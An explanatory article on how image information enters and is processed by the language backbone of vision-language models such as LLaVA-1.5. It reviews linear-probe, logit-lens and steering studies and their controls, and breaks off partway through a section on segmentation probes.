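# Where visual representations emerge inside the language model of a vision-language model

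## How an image enters a language model, and four meanings of "emerge"

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. The most common design joins two existing networks, an image encoder and a large language model. The encoder turns an image into a few hundred vectors (lists of numbers), and the language model predicts the next word from a sequence of vectors. A small trained map, called the connector, converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's input. The language model, also called the backbone, then runs image and text through the same stack of layers.

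Researchers disagree about whether a concept such as "dog" is already in usable form when the image vectors enter the backbone or takes shape only in the middle or late layers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that image vectors converge on the backbone's own text features only around layer 18 of 26. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that most image vectors are interpretable from the input onward. Part of the disagreement is over the word "emerge", which covers several different measurements. Telling them apart requires knowing what the vectors are and where they go.

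### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

Many of the studies use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM with a backbone of about seven billion parameters. The original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix as its connector. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and added question-answering data.

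Suppose the picture shows a dog on a lawn and the question is "What animal is this?" The software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. The patches go through CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture a vector similar to its caption's vector. Attention in this encoder runs in both directions, so the vector for a patch of fur can already hold information about the whole dog or the lawn.

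The connector then maps each of the 576 vectors to a visual token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same width as the backbone's word embeddings. It applies the same weights to each patch separately, so it cannot combine information from different patches. Unlike a text token, which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary with one learned vector, a visual token can be any point in the 4,096-dimensional space. The backbone needs no new components to process visual tokens, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as behaving like additional context.

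The backbone is Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, with 32 layers. A system message comes first in the sequence, then typically the 576 visual tokens and the question. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. If the model is correct, "dog" has the highest score. The model appends the word and repeats the process for the next one.

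Training has two stages, as *Imp* (2024) describes. The first trains only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. The second trains the connector and the backbone together, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder stays frozen throughout, meaning its weights do not change. In Liu and colleagues' recipe for the original LLaVA, the training loss counts only the words of the answer. This loss does not require the vector at an image position to predict a word, so any word-like content researchers find there is a by-product.

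### The residual stream, attention and the causal mask

Every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds two terms:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, information stays there until a later layer deletes it.

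An attention head computes, for each position, a set of weights over the positions it can read from. It takes a weighted sum of what it reads and writes the result into the residual stream at the receiving position. The weights come from

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are learned projections of the vectors, $d_k$ is their width, and $M$ is the causal mask. The mask is 0 for the current and all earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Language models have it because they learn by predicting the next word, and without it that word would leak into its own prediction.

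If the image precedes the question in a VLM's input, the mask prevents the vectors at the image positions from depending on the question at any layer. The vectors at all 576 positions are identical whether the question is "What animal is this?" or "Is the grass wet?" A study that reads image positions in this arrangement therefore measures how the backbone processes the picture regardless of the task. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that image positions in deep layers group into concepts that make sense both as pictures and as words, although those positions never attended to any text.

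The order is not universal. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the image placed at random before or after the first question, and *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes that visual tokens often go into the middle of the instruction. Any text before the image can affect the representations at the image positions, so a study has to report its prompt layout.

Unlike image positions, question positions contain nothing about the picture at the backbone's input, where they hold word embeddings from a lookup table. Any image information they hold later was carried there by attention, as is also true of the last position, where the answer forms. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) finds that when LLaVA is asked about the colour of an animal, attention heads in deep layers extract the colour from the image positions and bring it to the last position. If the question comes before the image, the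 question positions never receive any image information.

The mask also applies within the image. Each patch in the backbone can draw only on itself and earlier patches, so the bottom-right patch has access to all the others while the top-left patch has access to none of them. The encoder reduces this effect because it has already mixed information between patches in both directions. Still, a location in the backbone is specified by both layer and position. Two studies can therefore report different layers for the same concept and both be right, if one read the image positions and the other read the last position.

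### Other designs, and frozen against fine-tuned backbones

Connector-based models vary in how many visual tokens they pass on. LLaVA-NeXT encodes several crops of a large image plus a small overview, and Qwen2.5-VL downsamples its features before they reach the backbone, according to *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026). BLIP-2 uses an attention module, the Q-Former, to condense the patches into a smaller set of vectors that no longer correspond to places in the picture.

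In cross-attention models such as DeepMind's Flamingo, image vectors never join the text sequence. Instead, extra attention layers inside the backbone let text positions read from them. The backbone therefore has no image positions, and one can only ask at which layer the text positions come to represent, say, a dog. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes features from every fourth layer of the CLIP encoder and injects them at every fourth layer of Vicuna. A jump in visual information at layer 16 of that model could come from newly injected features rather than from the backbone's own processing.

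Natively multimodal models differ in their training. *Script* (2025) describes InternVL3, for example, as learning language and vision in a single stage, whereas LLaVA adds vision to an already trained language model. The components can be connected the same way in both cases.

For the question of emergence, the most important difference is whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen backbone learned all its weights from text, so it processes images using mechanisms it learned from text. Fine-tuning, as in LLaVA's second stage, can add mechanisms specific to images. Venhoff and colleagues kept the backbone frozen for this reason, and Krojer and colleagues did the same in their main experiments before studying off-the-shelf models.

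Some evidence suggests that the gap between frozen and fine-tuned language models is modest. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* concludes that visual instruction tuning mostly enhanced abilities Vicuna already had. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) found that detecting visual attributes relies on the language model's parameters, and that a connector trained against a frozen backbone adapts to use what the backbone has already learned. Neither result guarantees that a layer number measured in a frozen model holds for a fine-tuned one.

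### Where the question came from

The dispute goes back to *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), which trained only a linear map between a frozen image encoder and a frozen text-only language model, GPT-J, to write captions. With CLIP as the encoder, this method, called LiMBeR, scored 54.9 on the COCO image collection on CIDEr-D, a measure of agreement with human captions. The paper's own version of MAGMA, a system that also tunes the encoder and adds trainable parts to the language model, scored 47.5. LiMBeR with a random-weight encoder scored about 5.

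Merullo and colleagues also varied how much language the encoder had encountered in training. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with a network trained to classify images, and 13% with BEIT, which had learned from images alone. When a caption produced with BEIT named the wrong animal, it still tended to be one with similar properties. They interpret this to mean that text models and image models organise concepts in similar ways, so a linear map is enough to convert one model's representations into the other's.

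That leaves open how much the backbone, GPT-J, translates the map's output in its 28 layers. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested this on the BEIT version of LiMBeR in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. For 1,000 COCO images, they found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each visual token at the backbone's input and used CLIPScore to measure how well those words fitted the image. The words scored 19.17, about the same as words nearest to random vectors (19.22) and below the model's own captions (23.62). Because the input did not decode into fitting words but the model still produced good captions, they concluded that the translation happens inside the transformer. They also found individual neurons, most of them between layers 5 and 10, that respond to visual concepts and write related words into the residual stream.

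Later papers often credit the decoding result to LiMBeR, as Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) do in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. But Merullo and colleagues ran no such test and only remarked that the projected vectors do not correspond to discrete tokens. The actual evidence from 2023 comes from one model, whose encoder had never been trained on text. It also concerns only one kind of failure, because a vector can lie far from every entry in the embedding table and still hold the concept in a form that the next layer can use.

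### Four claims in one word

When a paper reports that a concept emerges at layer L, it may be making any of four claims.

The concept may become *decodable*, meaning that a trained classifier can read it from the vector. The standard test is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the model, collect vectors at layer L from labelled images, fit a linear classifier to them and measure its accuracy on new images. The result depends partly on the supervision that the labels provide, and the classifier may pick out a direction that the backbone does not use.

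It may become *readable in the vocabulary*, meaning that the model's own output matrix turns the vector into a fitting word. The test is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate vector as though the model ended there. Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens amounts to a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of being learned from labelled data. Readability is therefore a stricter condition than being decodable by a trained probe. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the lens misses what early layers represent, because the output matrix fits the vectors of the final layer.

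An image vector may become *aligned with text*, so that it resembles the vector the backbone forms for text with the same meaning. Researchers test this by comparing image vectors with vectors from real sentences, or by passing them through a sparse autoencoder trained on text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

The concept may also be *used*, meaning that changing the vector at that layer changes the answer. Researchers test this by blocking attention from chosen positions (attention knockout) or copying activations from one run into another (activation patching). Such an effect means little at the input, because all the model's information about the picture passes through the visual tokens there, so corrupting them will corrupt the answer. More informative experiments change one component of the vector, or find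 the layer after which changes to the image positions stop affecting the answer.

A toy backbone shows how these meanings of "emerge" can differ. Suppose its residual stream has three numbers and its vocabulary has three words. The output matrix scores "the" by the first number, "dog" by the second, and "cat" by the second with its sign reversed, and it ignores the third. When image patches enter the backbone, their third number is +1 for dog patches and −1 for cat patches. The layers gradually copy this difference into the second number.

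| Layer | Dog patch | Cat patch | Probe on third number | Scores for the dog patch (the, dog, cat) | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, −1) | always right | 3, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 16 | (3, 2, 1) | (3, −2, −1) | always right | 3, 2, −2 | 0.27 |
| 24 | (3, 4, 1) | (3, −4, −1) | always right | 3, 4, −4 | 0.73 |

A probe separates dogs from cats perfectly at layer 4. The logit lens returns "the" for both animals until some point between layers 16 and 24. At layer 16 "dog" ranks second, so a researcher who counts the top two words will report an earlier layer than one who counts only the top word.

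Suppose that the word "dog" in a written sentence has the vector (1, 0, 3) at layer 4, and "cat" has (1, 0, −3). The dog patch has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so it is aligned with text at layer 4, even though the logit lens returns "the" there. If the backbone instead kept the meaning of written words in a fourth number, the patch would be just as decodable but not aligned with text at all.

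Finally, suppose that the heads that feed the last position read only the second number, and only after layer 24. Flipping the sign of the third number at layer 4 changes the answer to "cat", because the layers in between copy the flipped sign into the second number. The same flip at layer 24 doesn't change the answer. The third number still separates dogs from cats perfectly at that layer, so it is still decodable, but the model no longer uses it.

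Real residual streams have ample room for information that the output matrix does not use. Elhage and colleagues found that word embeddings and output matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free.

### What the backbone can add

With the preceding text held fixed, the vectors at the image positions are a deterministic function of the encoder's output. Information theory then sets a ceiling. Write $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the encoder's output and $H^l$ for all the image-position vectors after layer $l$. The data-processing inequality gives

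$$I(X; H^l) \le I(X; H^0) \le I(X; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the encoder has lost the digits on a number plate, no layer of the backbone can recover them.

The ceiling applies to the image positions taken together. A single position can gain information about the picture without violating the ceiling, because attention can bring that information in from other patches.

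It also doesn't stop the backbone from guessing well. Merullo and colleagues warn of "LM runoff", in which a model that has recognised a beach may mention a sandcastle because sandcastles often follow beaches in text. In their visual question-answering test with four worked examples, GPT-J answered 37.0% of questions correctly without any image, 40.3% with CLIP's image vectors and 31.7% with BEIT's. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the concept came from the picture.

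The backbone can put the information into a more accessible form. Suppose two numbers in a vector are each 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. The vector determines the concept, but no linear probe can read it, because no straight line separates the two cases. One nonlinear layer can compute the answer and write it into a separate dimension, after which a linear probe is always right. Probe accuracy can therefore rise from layer to layer while the total information stays the same or falls.

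The same thing can happen before the backbone. Merullo and colleagues fine-tuned BEIT to classify images and connected it to the same frozen GPT-J with a linear map. The COCO caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The fine-tuned encoder received the same pictures and may even have discarded some detail, but it now represented categories in a form that a linear map could transfer to GPT-J. So probe results from inside a backbone need a baseline from the encoder's output. Without one, a high score at layer 15 could reflect processing the encoder had already done.

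### Counting layers

Backbones have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The backbone's input is at 0 and its last layer is at 1. Venhoff and colleagues report convergence at layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.69. Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their neurons in layers 5 to 10 of 28, a relative depth of 0.18 to 0.36.

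Papers differ on whether they count the input as a layer. Neo and colleagues place the best layer for their logit lens at 25.7 "out of 33" in LLaVA-1.5, although a 7B backbone has 32 layers; the extra one is presumably the input. The relative depth is 0.80 if their numbering starts at 0 and 0.77 if it starts at 1. This difference hardly matters for a result so late in the network, but it matters a great deal for claims about the start, where "layer 1" can mean the connector's raw output or the vectors after a full round of attention.

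Comparing models by relative depth also assumes that the stages of processing scale in proportion to the number of layers. Layer 18 of a 26-layer model and layer 22 of a 32-layer model are at nearly the same relative depth, but they may not do the same job, so small differences in relative depth between models deserve little weight.

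## Linear probes for objects and entities

Decodability takes the least equipment to test of the four claims, requiring only labelled images, stored activations and a linear classifier. But results conflict on where the class of a pictured object becomes decodable. In one study this happens only in the middle-to-late layers of LLaVA-1.5, while in another the class is decodable throughout a closely related model. Much of the conflict probably arises because the researchers probed different positions.

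### Training one classifier per layer

A researcher passes each labelled image through the frozen VLM together with a prompt and stores the vectors after every layer. One image produces hundreds of vectors per layer, so many studies pick a set of positions $P$, such as all the image positions, and average over them:

$$x_n^l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_{n,i}^l$$

Here $h_{n,i}^l$ is the residual stream for image $n$ at position $i$ after layer $l$. The probe at layer $l$ has a weight vector $w_c^l$ and a bias $b_c^l$ for each of the $C$ classes, and these turn the averaged vector into a probability for each class:

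$$p^l(c \mid x_n^l) = \frac{\exp(w_c^l \cdot x_n^l + b_c^l)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(w_k^l \cdot x_n^l + b_k^l)}$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training images,

$$\mathcal{L}^l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p^l(y_n \mid x_n^l)$$

where $y_n$ is the correct class of image $n$. An image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one whose correct class gets 0.1 adds 2.30. Every layer has its own probe, and training the probes leaves the VLM unchanged. The researcher then plots each probe's accuracy on held-out images against its layer. Guessing gives an accuracy of $1/C$ if the classes are equally common.

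High accuracy on the training images would not show that the vectors encode object classes here. A 50-class probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers has 204,850 weights and biases. If there are fewer training images than dimensions and their vectors are linearly independent, some linear probe will classify every training image correctly, even if the labels are random.

### A late rise at the question positions

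In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find out how early five VLMs recognise the entity in a picture. They wanted to explain why many VLMs recall fewer facts about a pictured entity than their backbones do when the text names it. Their explanation depends on the VLMs recognising the entity too late.

The researchers randomly selected 2,500 images from 50 classes in ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote one factual question for each image. The researchers gave it the image's class and tracked its recent questions so they could ask for a different type each time. At every layer, they averaged the residual stream over the question positions and trained a probe to predict the class.

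The paper reports a "20%/80% train-test split", or 500 training images (ten per class on average) and 2,000 test images. With that many test images, sampling error is about one percentage point, too small to produce a sharp change from layer to layer. The reverse split is more common in machine learning and would give 40 training images per class.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, a model of the same design built on Llama 3.1, probe accuracy is poor in the early layers and climbs steeply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it is high at every layer and varies little. Google trained Gemma 3 on images and text together from the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL has a connector, as LLaVA does, but its multimodal training used more than four trillion tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-style models form entity representations too late and that the other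 two form them immediately. They set no accuracy threshold for when an entity counts as represented, so their result identifies a range of layers rather than a specific one.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from poor accuracy in the early layers. The first is that the training set is small and the questions vary. The averaged vector contains the words of the question, which differ from image to image, as well as anything that attention has brought from the image. If the image contributes little in the early layers, a probe trained on ten examples per class may fail to find a weak but real signal among the differences in wording. Poor accuracy would then mean only that the class is hard to learn from ten examples, and information about it could still be present.

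The choice of classes also limits what the probe can show. ImageNet classes are kinds of things, such as a species or a household object, while the factual questions in the rest of the paper concern individual things, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier. A model could recognise a glacier at one depth and identify it as Perito Moreno at another, but the probe measures only the first.

### Recognition or transfer

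In the earliest layers, a probe at the question positions can use only information from the words. The image can improve the probe's accuracy only after attention has moved visual information from the image positions to the question positions. The layer at which accuracy rises therefore depends both on when that information forms at the image positions and on when attention moves it.

A probe at the question positions may improve after layer 16 for two different reasons. The backbone could need 16 layers to work out at the image positions that a picture shows a dog, with attention then copying the result to the question positions at once. Alternatively, "dog" could be decodable at the image positions from the input onward, but the attention heads that carry it to the question positions are all in layer 16. Only a probe at the image positions can distinguish late recognition from late transfer.

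In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged the residual stream over all image positions in LLaVA-NeXT and trained linear probes to distinguish the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet benchmark, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT is a successor to LLaVA-1.5 with the same main parts: a Vicuna-7B backbone, a CLIP encoder and a two-layer connector. Probes throughout the model performed on a par with classifiers trained directly on the output of dedicated image networks, and accuracy did not rise late in the model.

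This makes late transfer the better explanation of the LLaVA curves in *Too Late to Recall*. The comparison is indirect, since the two studies used different models, sets of classes and probably very different amounts of training data. A probe at the image positions of LLaVA-1.5, using the same 2,500 images and 50 classes, would allow a direct comparison.

A high, flat curve at the image positions reveals little about the backbone. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a class that is linearly decodable in the connector's output will stay decodable unless later additions cancel or obscure it. Rajaram and colleagues show that the class is decodable when the image enters LLaVA-NeXT and remains so in later layers, but their curve does not show that the backbone does anything with it.

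Other work on how information moves between positions also fits late transfer. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that visual information enters the question positions in two stages in the lower-to-middle layers, first general information about the picture and then information relevant to the question. The combined representation then passes to the last position, where the answer forms. An entity probe may respond mainly to the second stage, when attention heads move information about the subject of the question.

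Averaging over positions can make class information appear to arrive even later. If a question has 15 positions and the information first reaches only one of them, such as the word "animal", the average contains that signal at a fifteenth of its strength, mixed with the contents of the other 14. A probe on that position might succeed several layers before a probe on the average.

The same reasoning applies to the flat curves of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After the first layer, a question position has passed through only one attention step and one feed-forward step. If a linear probe can decode the class there, and that information comes from the image, then the encoder and connector must have done nearly all of the recognition, and the first layer's attention heads must already be moving the result to the question position. So the gap between these models and the LLaVA family could come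 from how early in its layers the backbone has learned to collect information from the image. Trillions of tokens of multimodal training give a backbone more opportunity to learn this than LLaVA-1.5's much smaller training set.

### Changing the question under a trained probe

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to classify ImageNet dog images by breed from the vector at the last position. They asked the model the same question about every image: "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." Using one question prevented the probes from learning breeds from the wording. They discarded any image for which the model did not give a confident "yes".

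Because the text is the same for every image, the vector at the last position is also the same at the backbone's input, and a probe there can do no better than chance. Any higher accuracy in later layers must come from image information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose slightly but consistently as early as layers 1 and 2, so some information about the breed reaches the last position by then. *Too Late to Recall* found poor accuracy at the question positions in the early layers of the same model. A fixed question and a larger training set would both help a probe detect a weak signal. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, of which Yu and Lee set aside 300 for testing.

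Their main experiment kept the trained probes and changed the question at test time. They made three kinds of change:

- They reworded the question without changing its meaning, replacing "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature".
- They replaced "animal" with "plane", which turns the correct answer from "yes" to "no".
- They asked for "1" or "0" in place of "yes" or "no".

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewording the question had little effect on the probe's accuracy in layers 1 to 4 but reduced it increasingly over the following layers. At layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40%. From about layer 14, accuracy on the reworded questions recovered, while accuracy on the "plane" question stayed low. When only the answer format changed, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee interpret these patterns as four stages of processing.

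| Stage | Pattern in the probe's accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Rewording makes little difference | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | Rewording lowers accuracy | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | Accuracy rises when only the answer format differs | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | Accuracy stays low if the correct answer has changed | 16–32 | 21–28 |

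The boundaries are approximate, and the paper also gives layers 5 to 13 as the second stage in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 backbone behaved much like LLaVA-1.5, and its peak for the changed answer format was in layers 10 to 15.

A fall in accuracy under a new question does not mean that the breed has become harder to decode, because the probe learned its weights from vectors produced by the old question. Suppose the new wording adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last position for every image. The probe's scores become

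$$W(x + \delta) + b = (Wx + b) + W\delta$$

so every image's scores shift by the same amount. Take a probe that gives beagles a score of +1 and pugs −1, and reads any positive score as "beagle". If the new wording adds 3 to every score, beagles get 4 and pugs get 2, and the probe calls them all beagles. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although the two breeds are exactly as far apart as before. A probe trained on the new question would be right every time.

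The experiment is therefore good evidence of which layers show the effects of the wording and the expected answer at the last position. The evidence is clearest in the late layers, where vectors for "yes" questions with different wording become similar and vectors for a "no" question stay different. The names of the stages imply more than this evidence shows. "Semantic reasoning" is based on a rise in accuracy over four layers in LLaVA-1.5, and a wording effect that fades over those layers would produce the same rise.

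The reasoning stage ends at a relative depth of 0.47 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 in Qwen2-VL. Yu and Lee attribute this difference to the backbone's architecture, because LLaVA-NeXT has similar stages to LLaVA-1.5 despite different training data and image processing. But Qwen2-VL is the only one of their three models with a backbone outside the LLaMA family, and its multimodal training also differs. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the early curve of the later Qwen2.5-VL to the scale of its multimodal training. Neither study has enough models to separate the effects of architecture from those of multimodal training.

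### One position at a time

Probing only an average over positions or only the last position doesn't show how information is spread across the sequence. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, trained a separate probe for every position at every layer of Molmo, an open VLM that places the visual tokens before the text. Their probes are small networks with two hidden layers rather than linear classifiers.

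The experiments used two sets of images: 8,220 synthetic pictures and a sample of 1,000 photographs from COCO. Each synthetic picture shows between 1 and 200 flat shapes on a white background, drawn from five shapes, ten colours and three sizes. On these pictures, the probes predicted properties such as the number of objects and the main colour. On the photographs, they predicted properties such as the complexity of the scene, in three grades, and the dominant "supercategory", COCO's term for a broad group such as animals or vehicles.

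Probe accuracy at the image positions hardly changed from layer to layer. At the text positions, it was already high after the first layer for most properties, and probes could predict the number of objects from almost every position in the sequence. The dominant supercategory, which is the property in the study closest to object identity, became predictable from the text positions only gradually. Molmo therefore shows immediate transfer for counts and slower transfer for kinds of object.

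A probe with hidden layers can succeed by computing a concept that no linear probe could read, such as whether exactly one of two numbers is 1. Hannan and colleagues therefore measure something closer to the total information at a position than to its form. One would expect such a measure to give a flat curve at the image positions, since the encoder has already spread information about the whole picture across the patches. The flat curve doesn't show whether the backbone reorganises that information into a more usable form across its layers.

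Some of Molmo's prompts also name shapes, colours or object categories, for example by asking whether two particular categories appear in the image. If the probes at the text positions were used on such prompts, part of their success after the first layer could come from the words in the prompt rather than the image.

### What the probe learns by itself

A trained probe's output depends on both the model's activations and the labels used to train the probe. With enough labels, the probe can learn a category that the model does not represent as a distinct category.

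If the average vectors of the entity probe's 50 classes are linearly independent, then for any division of the classes into two groups, some linear probe gives +1 to the average of each class in one group and −1 to the average of each class in the other. A researcher could therefore train a probe for "comes from Europe" that succeeds on new photographs even if the model has no representation of origin, because the probe would have memorised which classes belong in which group.

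To test whether the model represents a grouping of classes, a researcher can train a second probe on control labels, which assign each class to a group at random. If the random groups are as easy to learn as the real ones, the original probe's success reflects only that the classes can be told apart. When the labels are the classes themselves, a simpler control is to shuffle them across images. Accuracy on held-out images should then drop to chance, which is 2% for 50 classes. Higher accuracy would indicate a leak between the training and test images.

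Researchers can also design the test set so that memorising doesn't help. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read the coordinates of a coloured shape in a scatter plot with eight possible values on each axis. The training plots covered every x-value and every y-value but only 48 of the 64 combinations. The test plots used the other 16, so a probe that had only memorised the training positions would fail on them.

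Information that probes find in the language model may already be present in the encoder. Zhao and colleagues, in *The First to Know* (2024), trained linear probes on the scores that VLMs assign to the first word of their answers, and found that CLIP alone already contained a strong signal for solving the same tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues probed the encoder and the language model separately. They could decode the correct coordinates from the encoder even when the model's answer was wrong, and they attribute these errors to the handoff between vision and language.

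Rajaram and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers on several encoders, including CLIP, which makes their claim of strong performance easy to interpret. *Too Late to Recall* describes neither control labels nor an encoder baseline. The lack of control labels matters less than the lack of a baseline, because memorising the labels would not make probe performance rise at a particular depth. But if a probe with the same ten images per class did well on the connector's output, late recognition of the class could not explain the late rise in LLaVA.

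### From decodable to used

In Yu and Lee's set-up, a probe can read a dog's breed at the last position, even though the breed isn't needed to answer their question, since the answer is "yes" for every dog.

Molmo counts objects poorly when many of its visual tokens are removed, even though a probe can predict the count from almost any position. Hannan and colleagues removed visual tokens at random before they entered the backbone. With half of them gone, counting performance fell by about half, and with three quarters gone it was close to zero. They suggest that the model has learned to read the count from certain tokens only. The model may instead combine information from many positions to count, which would make each of them matter.

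Rajaram and colleagues tested directly whether the model uses the class information at image positions. They averaged the image-position vectors for one ImageNet class, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at all image positions. This method, called steering, changed what LLaVA-NeXT described. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. Steering worked best in the early layers and weakened with depth.

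They also set the vectors at all image positions to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions in the early layers but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would score well, but the effect of steering also weakens with depth. The class remains decodable at image positions in the later layers, where changing those positions no longer has much effect on the output.

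Directions taken from text steered the model no better than random vectors did. Rajaram and colleagues tried both the output-matrix vectors for the names of the two classes and the vectors that the backbone forms when it processes those names. In a separate test with sparse autoencoders, human raters found that the share of features responding to the same concept in images and in text grew with depth. The representations at LLaVA-NeXT's image positions thus seem to become more text-like in layers where the model has largely stopped using them. A probe trained on image labels would miss this change, because it can succeed whether or not the image representations match those of text.

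### Hints in the questions

GPT-4.1 had the image's class when it wrote each question for the entity probe. The probe took its input from the question's token positions, so the question could narrow the choice of class even without naming it. For example, "In which country did this breed originate?" rules out every class that is not an animal, and "How many strings does it usually have?" leaves little besides musical instruments. Asking for varied types of question does not prevent this.

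The size of the effect depends on how finely the questions sort the classes. If the wording divides 50 equally common classes into five equal groups, a reader who never sees the picture can guess right 10% of the time, compared with 2% without the question. With 25 groups, accuracy rises to 50%. Reaching 80% would require 40 groups, which is close to revealing the class.

*Too Late to Recall* describes no text-only control. Its curves also begin after the first layer, so they omit the backbone's input, where the question positions contain only words and a probe would measure the hints directly. For a probe that detects false statements by VLMs, *Structural Graph Probing* (2026) reports two text-only baselines that don't use the model's activations, one trained on the average word2vec embedding of the prompt's words and the other on the prompt's length. Similar classifiers could be trained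 on the 2,500 questions in a few minutes.

Hints in the questions alone probably do not explain why Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ from the LLaVA models. The paper describes one question per image, so all five models apparently received the same text. If a simple classifier could identify the class from the wording, accuracy should also have been high in the early layers of the LLaVA models, but it was poor. LLaVA-MORE strengthens this argument because its curve has the same shape as LLaVA-1.5's, even though its Llama 3.1 backbone is much more recent than the Llama 2 models behind LLaVA-1.5.

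The hints could still widen the gap. The models have different tokenizers and word embeddings, so a linear probe may read the same hint more easily in one model than in another. Hints also make weak visual information more useful. If the text establishes that the image shows a dog, a faint visual signal is enough to identify the breed, so a model that transfers a little visual information early would get a large boost in accuracy.

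The questions themselves could contribute to the late rise in LLaVA. A language model that reads about a breed developed to herd sheep on the Scottish border may form a representation of a border collie in its middle layers without any picture. Running the questions through the backbones without images would measure this effect at every layer. A more decisive experiment would pair each question with a picture from another class and record whether the probe predicts the class in the question or the one in the picture.

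## Probes for segmentation, correspondence and depth

When probe accuracy stays flat across layers, it doesn't show whether the backbone improves the visual tokens or only carries them. Tasks that need an answer for every patch are a sharper test, because the token for a patch of fur must itself encode "dog" and the probe can't average over the whole image. They also allow the same measurement at the encoder's output, at the connector's output and in the backbone, a comparison that most object probes lack. The backbone's representations are better than those of some encoders and worse than those of others, and several studies find that quality drops again in the later layers.

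### The tasks and their scores

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "grass" or "dog", to every pixel. Correspondence means finding the point in one image that matches a given point in another, for example the left ear of two different dogs or the same object in successive video frames. Depth estimation predicts how far each part of the scene is from the camera, or which of two objects is nearer.

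The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For a class $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels correctly labelled $c$, $FP_c$ the pixels wrongly labelled $c$, and $FN_c$ the pixels of class $c$ that got another label. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and a probe labels six dog pixels as grass and two grass pixels as dog.

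| Class | True pixels | Predicted pixels | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 60 | 64 | 58 | 66 | 0.88 |
| Sky | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
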